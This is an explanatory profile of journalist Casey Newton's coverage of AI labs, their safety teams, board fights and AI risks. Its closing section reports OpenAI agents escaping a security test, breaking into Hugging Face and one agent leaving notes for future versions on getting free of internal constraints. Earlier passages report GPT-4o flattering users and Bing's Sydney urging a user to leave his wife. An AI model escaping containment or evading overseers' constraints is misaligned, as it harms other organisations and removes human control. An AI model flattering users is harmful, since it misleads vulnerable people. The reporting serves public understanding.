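# Casey Newton's reporting on AI companies, their safety teams and the risks of AI

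## Who is Casey Newton, and how did he come to cover AI?

Casey Newton is an American technology journalist who founded and edits Platformer, an independent newsletter on technology companies and democracy. He and Kevin Roose, a former New York Times columnist, host Machine Gods, a twice-weekly show about artificial intelligence that they own and make with NPR, the American public radio network. From 2022 to 2026 they hosted Hard Fork, the Times's weekly technology podcast. Before covering AI, Newton spent most of his career writing about social media companies such as Facebook and Twitter and how they decide what people may post.

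### From social networks to Platformer

Newton graduated in journalism from Northwestern University in 2002 and has worked as a reporter since. He covered the Arizona legislature for The Arizona Republic, then moved to San Francisco to write about technology companies. In 2013 he joined The Verge, a technology news site, where he became Silicon Valley editor and, in October 2017, started a daily newsletter called The Interface. Around that time, he writes in *About Platformer*, revelations that foreign actors had manipulated Facebook and Twitter ended his "old, blinkered assumption" that social networks were harmless fun, and he began to cover the companies as "quasi-states" as well as businesses.

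His best-known work at The Verge was a year-long series, which grew out of readers' tips, on the contract workers who review what people post on Facebook. Some of these content moderators developed post-traumatic stress disorder. In Platformer's founding post, Newton wrote that after the series one of Facebook's biggest vendors quit the business and Facebook agreed to a $52 million settlement with its workforce. He argued from such cases that public pressure is often the only immediate way to move the largest technology companies, because only a handful of people run them.

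Platformer began on October 5, 2020, at $10 a month for four issues a week. Newton wanted to show that readers could pay for a reporter directly, and he thought a publication that did not depend on technology companies for traffic or advertising could see them more clearly. (It has since taken sponsors; an issue of April 2026 carried an advertisement for an AI product from the software company Atlassian.)

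The newsletter began on Substack, a publishing service that takes a tenth of its writers' subscription income. Newton left in January 2024. Before deciding, he investigated the Nazi newsletters there, as he recounts in the transcript of Stanford Law School's *Casey Newton On His Holiday Reading List*. An article in The Atlantic had identified such newsletters, and one of Substack's founders had responded that the company disliked Nazis but would not cut off their income. Newton and his managing editor, Zoe Schiffer, asked journalists and extremism researchers for the worst examples, received about 40 sites, read them over the winter holidays and judged seven to be openly pro-Nazi in the 1930s sense. Substack had already removed one. It agreed that five of the other six broke its rules, but promised only to keep reviewing complaints case by case.

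Newton conceded that six blogs was a small number. He left Substack because it had added a Twitter-like feed and more recommendations, so such a blog could now appear next to his own. He moved to Ghost, an open-source publishing system whose chief executive told him it removes Nazis from its hosted service. By then, according to TheWrap's *Tech News Site Platformer Quits Substack Over Pro-Nazi Content*, Platformer had grown from 24,000 free subscribers to more than 170,000.

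### A crypto podcast that became an AI podcast

In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) recalls that Silicon Valley was in the middle of a cryptocurrency mania when he and Roose pitched Hard Fork in 2021. They assumed they would cover the attempt to rebuild the internet on the blockchain, the shared ledger on which cryptocurrencies run. The name comes from that plan, since a hard fork is a change of rules that splits a blockchain in two. Roose writes in *Leaving The Times* that the first pitch was for a three-host show called "Not Gonna Make It", a taunt that crypto enthusiasts aimed at people who stayed out. The Times turned that down, then came back to the pair when another host left and it had an empty slot for a technology show.

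Hard Fork launched in October 2022, when crypto was already in decline. One of its first episodes covered the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX. Newton says he is still haunted by the thought that if the show had started a little earlier, FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, would have come on and "beguiled us".

OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks into the show's run. Newton says that after using it briefly, he and Roose were taking the technology and its makers "extremely seriously". They began regularly hosting executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and from the start asked them how they planned to build their systems safely. AI had become the show's main subject by February 2023, when Roose published his long conversation with an erratic version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and for most of its run the show was organized around understanding AI better.

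The turn to AI was a little less sudden than this suggests. The Times's launch text, published in Editor & Publisher as *Introducing 'Hard Fork,' a new podcast from The New York Times*, already listed AI-generated art among the show's topics, along with the metaverse and the possible end of social media. Newton had also written in 2022 about the creative promise of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Roose credits the show's early growth partly to another story, Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, on which Newton was breaking frequent scoops.

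The new beat had its own vocabulary. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, which are systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce language. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Existential risk is the possibility that AI kills all or most people or permanently ends human control of the future, which is a larger harm than any Newton had covered on social networks.

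### The question he put to his readers

In May 2023 Newton admitted that he did not know how to write about AI. Platformer's *Why I'm having trouble covering AI* contrasts the views of two pioneers of the field. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google, in part to speak freely about the dangers, while Jürgen Schmidhuber thought the fears were misplaced. Newton reasoned that a reporter who believes Hinton might mention the danger in every AI story, however harmless the product, while one who believes Schmidhuber would write about features and how people use them. He noted that more researchers agreed with Hinton, and that safety researchers he had recently met had made a convincing case that the public had not yet grappled with the risk. But he also raised the writer Max Read's worry that warnings of doom may only advertise the companies that issue them.

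Newton was influenced by the memory of 2016, when critics accused technology reporters of having hyped the platforms and ignored the consequences. That criticism was about things that had already happened, but with AI he would have to judge in advance. He settled on two small changes. He would keep covering new products, but with what he called baseline skepticism, and he added a statement to Platformer's About page that fears of massive disruption "may be justified, and require urgent attention". He also asked readers to suggest better ideas.

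Dozens of readers wrote back. A week later, on the day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first testified before Congress, Newton published their advice as seven principles in Platformer's *How you want me to cover artificial intelligence*. One was "Predict less, explain more." An anonymous reader asked why anyone would expect a technology journalist to judge who is right when the experts disagree, and another urged him to follow daily developments instead of speculating. Readers agreed most that he should avoid hype, especially when talk of the far future hides present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They also wanted strict definitions, since people call both large language models and self-driving cars "AI", as well as attention to the people who build the systems and the people they affect, judgments on products and strategy, and clarity about tradeoffs. The last principle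 was to remember that nothing is inevitable, and Newton promised to make fewer anxious predictions.

These were subscribers who chose to write in, so their answers show what his audience wanted but little about the wider public. Their advice also partly conflicts with the About page, where Newton tells every new subscriber that fears of massive disruption may be justified, which is already a view of the future, though a hedged one. Newton kept both, and in much of his later work he reports the week's events while holding to the belief that they could lead somewhere very bad.

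### How he works

Newton described his routine to Platformer's readers in April 2026. He starts most mornings on Signal, the encrypted messaging app, where tips arrive among publicity pitches. Following up a good tip takes many phone calls, perhaps a meeting in person, and often a search for more sources. A daily newsletter leaves little time for that, so since 2017 he had reported scoops when he could and filled the other days with news analysis, adding his own reporting where possible. Over the years, the balance shifted toward analysis.

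Newton's Platformer columns often mix reporting with opinion, so readers have to separate the evidence about a company, such as leaked internal discussions and accounts from unnamed employees, from the argument he builds on it. The scoops he listed with pride that April included internal conversations at Meta about software he called "AI-training spyware", and OpenAI's closure of its mission alignment team. He also writes first-person accounts of trying AI tools. His columns about the AI industry open with a disclosure that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

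In the April column, Newton announced a change of format, which he attributed to AI. He had built an automated briefing that ran while he slept and found interesting stories about as well as he did. He concluded that summaries of links had lost their value and that analysis might be next. He had promised in 2023 to predict less, but he staked his business on this forecast by giving up his fixed schedule of three columns a week. Free subscribers would get one column a week and paying subscribers a second, in the form of a reporter's notebook, plus other stories whenever he had something new to report.

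The podcast, by contrast, depended on access. Roose counts two interviews with Altman, two with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and three with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in roughly 200 episodes. The hosts also talked to academics, teachers, students and doctors. But the show was a conversation between friends, and both men valued its looseness. Newton told Longform he had come around to the idea that people "like to be a little bit confused" by talk they only partly follow. Roose liked being able to say that he did not know what to make of something and to come back to it a month later. "We can change our minds," he said. An offhand remark on Hard Fork is therefore weaker evidence of what Newton firmly believes than a column he has written.

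### Machine Gods and "AI realism"

In June 2026 Roose announced that he was leaving the Times to start a company with Newton. He expected Hard Fork to end in August, but Newton wrote his farewell column on September 17, the day before the final episode. On September 16 the two had presented their new company, Machine Gods Media. *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that they own it in equal shares and that Platformer remains a separate business. NPR distributes the show, sells its advertising and plans to put it on the radio in early 2027. Newton told Flynn and Fischer that he was drawn partly by radio's reach among people close to Washington policymaking at a critical time for AI regulation. In NPR's announcement (2026), he also cited the chance to bring independent reporting to millions of people for free, when independent publications are always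 tempted to retreat behind a paywall.

The show started in the week of October 19 with some funding from outside sources, including the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). The first episode covered misbehaving AI agents and the government's response. For the second, the hosts invited two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired.

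Newton and Roose (2026), in *Introducing Machine Gods*, call their approach "AI realism" and place it between skepticism and accelerationism. The skeptics, among whom they count Gary Marcus and Emily Bender, start from the view that flaws in large language models will keep them from anything like superintelligence. The accelerationists want government to help the technology advance and spread as fast as possible. Newton and Roose suggest that self-interest influences both groups: an academic may have spent a career on rival methods, and an investor may own shares in AI companies. The same charge could be made against Newton and Roose, since their company is launching with a show about AI and also gains if AI turns out to matter.

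The two poles in this scheme do not include people who fear catastrophe, although Roose had told Flynn and Fischer a month earlier, "We are not doomers." Newton and Roose treat these people with more respect than they give either camp. They write that the people now issuing warnings "have been right about a lot of things for a long time", and that realism requires honesty about this even when the subject is depressing. They admit to "doomer moments" of their own, but they refuse to be doomer journalists because they believe that coverage with room only for panic leaves people feeling helpless, and they want to ask what could go right as well as what is bad.

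AI realism assumes that the technology is powerful, which most skeptics dispute, but leaves the outcome open, so it is not a midpoint between optimism and pessimism. The hosts call this openness about the outcome "considered uncertainty". They expect neither a preordained dystopia nor the utopia that some boosters have promised, and they believe choices over the next few years will decide the outcome. Newton had ended his readers' list in 2023 with what became AI realism's first tenet, that nothing is inevitable.

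## What has he reported about safety teams and oversight inside AI companies?

Newton's reporting on AI safety is mostly about the people who can tell an AI company to slow down, such as ethics staff, board members and employees who quit in protest, and what happens when they try. He and his colleagues broke some of these stories. He commented on others, including several of the biggest about OpenAI, after other reporters had published them, sometimes adding details of his own.

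### Microsoft's ethics and society team

On March 13, 2023, Zoe Schiffer and Newton reported in Platformer that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. Their story, *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, draws on interviews with current and former employees, a recording of an internal meeting and a staff memo.

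Microsoft's ethics and society team was at its largest in 2020, with about 30 engineers, designers, philosophers and others. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's principles, but a former employee said that people in product teams would read them and not know how they applied. The ethics and society team showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed. It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine the harm a product might do. The team's last big task was to look for risks in Microsoft's plan to build OpenAI's technology into all its products.

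In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people, with most members moving to other jobs at the company. Platformer obtained audio of the meeting in which John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, told staff about the change. He said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's latest models and the ones after them to customers quickly was "very very high." One employee asked him to reconsider, because the team worried about Microsoft's effects on society and thought the negative ones were significant. Montgomery declined, but he assured staff that the team was "evolving" and not going away, since more of its work would happen inside individual product teams. On March 6, 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call with Montgomery that the company was eliminating the team.

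The memo concerned Bing Image Creator, a Microsoft tool that makes pictures from text with OpenAI's DALL-E. In tests, a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's work. The team warned that this could hurt artists and that their complaints could damage Microsoft's brand. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they generated, even images that replicated someone else's work. The team's proposals included blocking prompts that named living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither proposal and launched the tool in a handful of countries anyway. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address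 the memo's concerns.

Microsoft said of the layoffs that its Office of Responsible AI was still there and that its overall investment in responsibility work was rising. Schiffer and Newton also noted that three groups at the company still worked on the issue. Fortune's *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) reports a fuller answer from a spokesperson, who said the company had spent six years adding people to its product teams to make sure they followed its principles, and had expanded the central office too. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin who had once visited Microsoft, told Meyer that this arrangement was probably not stable in the long term without the extra team at the center. Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team while going all out on ChatGPT* quotes Duri Long of Northwestern University, who was concerned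 about the timing because Microsoft was adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine.

The recording is strong evidence about the October cut, because a senior executive told his own staff that it resulted from pressure to ship. It is weaker evidence about the final closure five months later, which came while Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people. The evidence linking the closure to haste comes from team members, who said that leaders had lost interest in long-term thinking as they tried to beat rivals to market. The memo shows that staff foresaw the trouble with artists before launch. It is unclear whether Microsoft did enough about it, because its published reply does not describe the modifications. The company also gave no figures for its other responsibility staff. Its claim of rising investment may well be true, but it does not fully answer the employees' complaint that nobody was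 left whose main job was to turn the principles into design.

Schiffer and Newton concluded from the case that such teams, at their best, help colleagues catch problems before a product ships. But the teams are also paid to say "no" or "slow down" in organizations that often do not want to hear it, and they document risks in writing, which could cause legal trouble if the documents surfaced in a lawsuit. Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, which was a large commercial temptation.

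In June 2024 Newton connected this to what he had seen at social networks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and, for a while, gives their work priority. Then executives lose enthusiasm, commercial incentives take over and the team's funding shrinks. Some of its members go public, as Frances Haugen did at Meta. Finally the company dissolves the team in a reorganization and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Newton saw a slightly different version at Google, which had fired the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 after she published a paper critical of large language models. Microsoft, which he does not list, also fits the cycle well, including Montgomery's promise that product teams would take over the work. Still, Newton is generalizing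 from a few famous conflicts. Safety teams that keep their budgets and win their arguments rarely make news, so his cases cannot show how common the cycle is.

### The board that fired Sam Altman

On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit board was a stronger check than any ethics team. It controlled the business, and under the company's charter it could halt work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a human can. Less than two months before the crisis of November 2023, Newton asked Helen Toner, one of the directors, on stage at the Code Conference whether she would ever use that power. He admits that he worded the question badly, as if she might shut down the whole company, and she did not answer.

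On Wednesday, November 15, Newton and Roose interviewed Sam Altman for Hard Fork. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recounts that Newton had run into Altman a few days before OpenAI's developer conference, and Altman suggested a conversation about AI's long-term future. The hosts asked him about copyright, open-source development, how to build AI responsibly and how to avoid the worst outcomes. Two days later, OpenAI's board fired Altman, which stunned Newton. In an emergency episode the following Monday, he and Roose discussed the weekend's events and then played the interview.

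Newton's column of the same day is mostly analysis of what others had reported, and its main question is why the board acted at all. The board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, then told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and the new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, also denied that a specific disagreement on safety was the reason. In Newton's view, these statements all but exonerated Altman, and the directors' silence made him the hero of the story. More than 95 percent of employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. Newton concluded that the board had overreached in a fight it could never have won. He wrote that it had a duty to OpenAI as an institution as well as to the mission, and that it "failed entirely"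 in its duty to the institution.

He also thought the board had been right to worry. OpenAI's founders had chosen a nonprofit because they did not want a single for-profit company to control superintelligence, so the directors' job was explicitly to put safety ahead of money. Yet The Atlantic reported that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT largely because it feared Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot. Altman had also launched a cryptocurrency project, Worldcoin, and other outlets had reported that he was raising a venture fund and seeking billions for a company to make AI chips. Platformer called the chip company an obvious conflict of interest, since more chips could speed up the technology that OpenAI was supposed to develop cautiously. These are reasons a board might distrust its chief executive, but they do not establish why this board fired Altman, and Shear had said it did not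 fire him over safety.

A week later, after Altman's return, Newton had new information from people close to OpenAI and its board. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reports that once a majority of directors was willing to fire Altman, they moved quickly because they expected him to use enormous resources to fight them if he found out. This left them no time to plan for the employees' reaction. Newton also found that the directors had won more than it seemed. Altman's side had first demanded that all of them resign. By holding out for a few days, they kept Adam D'Angelo on the board, gained a say in choosing new members and secured an independent investigation. They had considered Bret Taylor, who now joined the board, before the crisis, but could not agree on any new member then.

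The same column addressed a Reuters report that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity, which many readers connected with an AI model called Q*. Newton's sources told him that the board never received such a letter, or another one, supposedly from OpenAI staff, that Elon Musk had shared on X. This does not strictly contradict Reuters, since someone could have written a letter that never arrived, but it did weaken the theory that a secret breakthrough had led to the firing. All of these findings rest on unnamed sources, some of whom may have wanted to defend the board.

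Newton predicted that the departing directors would eventually speak. In May 2024, Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, argued in The Economist that nobody could trust an AI company to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024). Newton returned to Altman's firing in 2025 in Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*, where he credits a new book with the most thorough explanation so far and asks whether it would have mattered if people had known at the time. The blogger asator, in *Warum wurde Sam Altman 2024 gefeuert?*, quotes him repeating there his verdict from 18 months earlier, that the directors had overplayed their hand and failed as stewards of the institution.

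### Resignations, exit agreements and a disputed voice

Newton's main column on OpenAI's troubles in May 2024, *OpenAI loses its voice* in Platformer, links three stories that others had broken. He argues that the company had not been the same since Altman's return.

OpenAI's best-known safety researchers left in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a leader of the group that had deposed Altman, announced his departure on May 14, and Jan Leike quit three days later. The two had led the superalignment team, which OpenAI created in July 2023 to work on the alignment of advanced AI. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, but disbanded it after less than a year. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Newton argues that people wrongly blamed AI safety advocates for Altman's firing in November, so the company gave their work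 less priority when he returned. Leike's complaint supports the claim that safety work lost priority. The claim about blame is Newton's inference, and Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for "quite some time".

Vox had uncovered the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. They forbade criticism of the company for life, and even any mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign stood to lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Newton mentioned this briefly, along with Altman's apology. According to Fortune, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the provision. Two days after Newton's column, Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on his account. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior executives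 had signed papers containing such terms.

Newton wrote most about the actress Scarlett Johansson. In a statement published by NPR, she said that Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT and she had declined, but OpenAI had then released a voice called Sky that even her closest friends could not tell from hers. Altman had tried again through her agent two days before a big demonstration of the voice, and had posted the title of *Her*, a film in which Johansson plays an AI assistant. OpenAI withdrew Sky after letters from her lawyers but said it had not intended a resemblance. Newton added from his own reporting that Altman had earlier told him OpenAI would not build AI tools that doubled as romantic companions, which the flirtatious demonstration seemed to contradict.

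He then went further than the evidence allowed. Newton wrote that there had never been any legitimate confusion, and that Altman had asked, Johansson had declined, and the company had gone ahead with a voice as close to hers as it could get. He called the result a "voice clone". Within days The Washington Post examined documents and recordings and spoke to casting directors and to the agent of the actress who had recorded Sky. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Didn't Copy Scarlett Johansson's Voice for ChatGPT, Records Show*, OpenAI hired the actress months before Altman contacted Johansson. That rules out Newton's claim that the company turned to an imitation after Johansson refused, but not the narrower criticism that Altman promoted the likeness while still trying to get her consent.

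On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from warning about risks. Roose reported it in the Times, and Newton commented the same day in the column that sets out his cycle of safety teams. Newton wrote that he naturally sympathizes with insiders who warn of problems that have not happened yet, because journalists often do the same, but he found the charges thin. The only specific complaint in Roose's article, from the former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, and Microsoft denied it.

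Platformer suggests that the signers may have been vague because their agreements forbade them to say more. Newton still criticized such letters for failing to connect general alarm to particular products and decisions, or to describe what safe development would look like. He preferred a 165-page paper on the path to superintelligence and its dangers, published that day by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the superalignment team. Newton ended by endorsing a modest demand that AI companies prioritize alignment research and let their staff talk openly about the risks they see.

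### OpenAI's leaders and the fired researchers in 2026

Platformer's scoop about the mission alignment team concerned OpenAI's staff, but Newton has also covered the company's leadership. *OpenAI is getting weird again* (2026) looked at how a strange purchase, a reshuffle of executives and an investigation by The New Yorker were raising questions ahead of a planned stock market listing. The reporter Ronan Farrow also came on Hard Fork to discuss his investigation of Altman. He said that a remarkable number of people who had dealt with Altman accused him of lying repeatedly. OpenAI's board had made a similar accusation in 2023 without giving details.

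OpenAI fired the researchers Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, along with their colleague Jasmine Wang, about three weeks before Balesni and Korbak appeared on the second episode of Machine Gods. The Wall Street Journal broke the news, and Newton and Roose got the first interview, which NPR also ran on *All Things Considered*. In *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, Balesni and Korbak told Roose and Newton (2026) that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

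Both men had worked on the investigation of OpenAI's agents after the agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and Korbak was their technical contact. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports what all three former employees wrote on X. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. He feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove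 it.

OpenAI rejects this account. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader agreed "strongly" with the researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators. The research leader also wrote that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns.

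The dispute affects more than the three researchers who were fired, because outside auditors depend on employees who are willing to explain what the auditors are looking at. If the researchers are right, giving those explanations has become risky at OpenAI. The company says they mishandled confidential material and that their views on safety had nothing to do with the firings. Balesni and Korbak gave their side in the first interview, but OpenAI's public statements on the firings did not say what information the researchers are accused of mishandling, and outsiders would need to know that to judge between the two accounts.

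## How dangerous does Newton think AI is, and what does he want done?

Newton has argued since early 2023 that AI companies are moving too fast. At first he worried mainly that society could not absorb the technology at that speed. In 2025 he wrote more about the harm chatbots do to individual users. Since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company, he has argued that the labs do not fully control what they build.

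### From Sydney to the open letter

In February 2023 Roose spent about two hours talking to the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which ran on OpenAI's technology. It used the name Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. Its messages described fantasies of hacking and spreading misinformation, and later declared love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. The week before, Roose had liked the new Bing so much that he planned to make it his default search engine. After the conversation, he wrote in the Times that he worried less about chatbots' factual mistakes than about their power to talk people into harmful acts. He and Newton discussed the conversation on that week's Hard Fork.

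Sydney's messages are poor evidence that the chatbot wanted anything, because Roose had deliberately steered it toward dark subjects and a language model tends to continue a conversation in the same direction. They are better evidence about Microsoft, which had released the product without knowing how it would behave in a long chat. The company responded by limiting the length of conversations.

At the end of March, Newton backed a call for AI labs to pause work on their most powerful systems, in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, had signed an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. They wanted a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signers feared a race to build digital minds that nobody could control, but Newton's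 reasons were more practical. He wrote about a fake photograph of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat, which had fooled him that weekend, and about a leaked Meta language model that someone soon had running on a laptop. Companies were also cutting their ethics teams, and OpenAI had begun connecting GPT-4 to the internet through plug-ins.

Newton accepted much of the criticism of the letter. Emily Bender had called it a "hot mess", partly because talk of doom makes AI companies look more powerful than they are. Some of the people first listed as signers had never signed, and Musk, the institute's main funder, had AI ambitions of his own. Newton also took seriously the columnist Ezra Klein's argument that business models matter more than speed, because AI that depends on advertising could manipulate people however slowly it was developed. He still thought a brief pause was a minor request.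 He had learned from covering social media that lies spread faster than anyone can moderate them, and that the networks became more resilient when they slowed viral posts. He did not know whether the alarmists were right, but he thought the harms they predicted were more likely if the industry did not slow down.

The comparison with social media fits fake images and propaganda, which do their damage once the public has the tools, better than it fits a model that misbehaves before its release. Newton's column moves between pausing the development of larger models and pausing their release. A delay in release gives schools and regulators time to prepare, but a company can keep training and testing stronger systems in the meantime, and the 2026 attack began in internal tests of that kind. Newton did anticipate this risk when he wanted the government to decide how far to limit models' access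 to the wider internet.

The labs did not pause. By June 2024 Newton was writing in Platformer that the conversation about AI safety seemed to be going nowhere.

### Flattery, dependence and companion chatbots

Harm to users gave Newton something more concrete to write about. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy sued the companion chatbot company Character.ai, blaming it for his suicide. Hard Fork interviewed her. In March 2025, in Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, Newton discussed two studies by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In one, they analyzed more than 4 million ChatGPT conversations from 4,076 people and surveyed those people about how the chats had made them feel. In the other, they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Most users treated it as ordinary software. But heavy users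 tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent, and to have less contact with other people. The top tenth of users were the most concerning.

Newton told readers that the studies did not show heavy use causing loneliness. He thought they suggested that lonely people seek out chatbots, although a correlation cannot establish that either. But he wanted companies to prepare for the danger that a compelling companion would draw people away from human contact, and that they would then have to pay to keep the relationship going. He asked companies to look for early signs of unhealthy attachment and to nudge people who had been chatting for hours. He wrote that lawmakers should warn companies against getting lonely users hooked and then raising the price. He still expected chatbots to be a net positive in many people's lives.

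A month later, OpenAI gave him an example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users even when that harms them. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version congratulated one person for stopping prescribed medication and overestimated users' IQs by 40 points or more. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it conceded that the model had also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

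Newton thought chatbots' flattery had a deeper cause than one bad update. He explained in Platformer's *The AIs are trying too hard to be your friend* that developers train chatbots partly on which answers users prefer, and users mostly prefer flattery. A company that wants growth therefore has a reason to keep the flattery. Audrey Watters went further in *Sycophancy as a Service*, writing that the pursuit of engagement drives almost all digital business, not only AI.

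His larger fear was about alignment. He argued that people are teaching models to conceal their honest observations by rewarding compliments and marking down criticism, which could make stronger models harder to align or even to understand. The April episode supports his account of the incentives, but it does not show that GPT-4o reached a candid judgment and then hid it, because the model may only have learned to produce pleasing text.

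In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in any given week, 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15 percent expressed suicidal intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Newton put the first group at 560,000 people and each of the others at 1.2 million. The estimates don't show how many of these people ChatGPT made worse. Newton acknowledged this limitation and noted that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year.

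OpenAI said that it had changed the model and that responses that broke its guidelines had fallen by 65 to 80 percent since August. It had also asked 170 physicians and psychologists to review more than 1,800 responses. They found 39 to 52 percent fewer bad responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o, though they disagreed up to 29 percent of the time about whether a response was desirable. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, told Newton that the company was exploring easier ways to connect people to an expert or an emergency contact, perhaps at the press of a button.

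Newton welcomed the research but doubted that the incentives had changed. He noticed that OpenAI's published sample answer to a user who preferred ChatGPT to people ended by asking what made talking to ChatGPT better. He also cited an experiment in which Stanford researchers had more than 1,000 volunteers discuss personal situations with chatbots. Those who got flattering answers felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to patch up arguments, but they trusted the chatbots more. Science published the study in March 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that all 11 leading systems the researchers tested were sycophantic to some degree.

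Some companies did act. Character.ai barred minors from open-ended chats in the autumn of 2025, and Platformer called it the first big developer to say that AI companions were not safe for under-18s. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 but brought it back for paying subscribers after an outcry from users, some of whom had grown attached to it. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). At ChatGPT's size, that is still hundreds of thousands of people. Platformer called GPT-4o OpenAI's "most dangerous model" and thought the tensions it had exposed were as tricky as ever.

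The newest models encourage delusions much less often. In August 2026, Newton's colleague Ella Markianos wrote about a study by the evaluation lab Transluce in an item below Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. In Transluce's conversations with simulated users, GPT-4o encouraged delusions 82 percent of the time and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol about 6 percent. Grok 4.5, from Musk's AI company, still did so 36 percent of the time. Simulated users cannot become dependent on a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether newer models cause less dependence, the harm that Newton thought companies had least reason to fix.

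### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Reuters then reported that one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints. When Newton posted about the notes on Bluesky, many replies were dismissive. He answered them in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026), which continued an argument with AI skeptics that he began in a 2024 essay.

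Some people had called the attack a marketing stunt. Newton replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, had not noticed for several days and had ended up dealing with law enforcement, and he doubted that any publicity was worth that. Others said that software has no intentions, so there was nothing to fear. Newton agreed that describing models as if they were people can excuse their makers from responsibility, but he argued that a lab can be responsible for its models and still not fully control them. A third group said the agents were only imitating the hacker stories in their training data. Newton thought this might be partly true and that it should make people more worried.

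Readers did not have to trust OpenAI on the facts of the break-in, at least, because Hugging Face, the victim, published its own technical account. In *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, the blog Pixel Envy found that evidence ample but wondered why "a handful" of Bluesky replies had bothered Newton so much.

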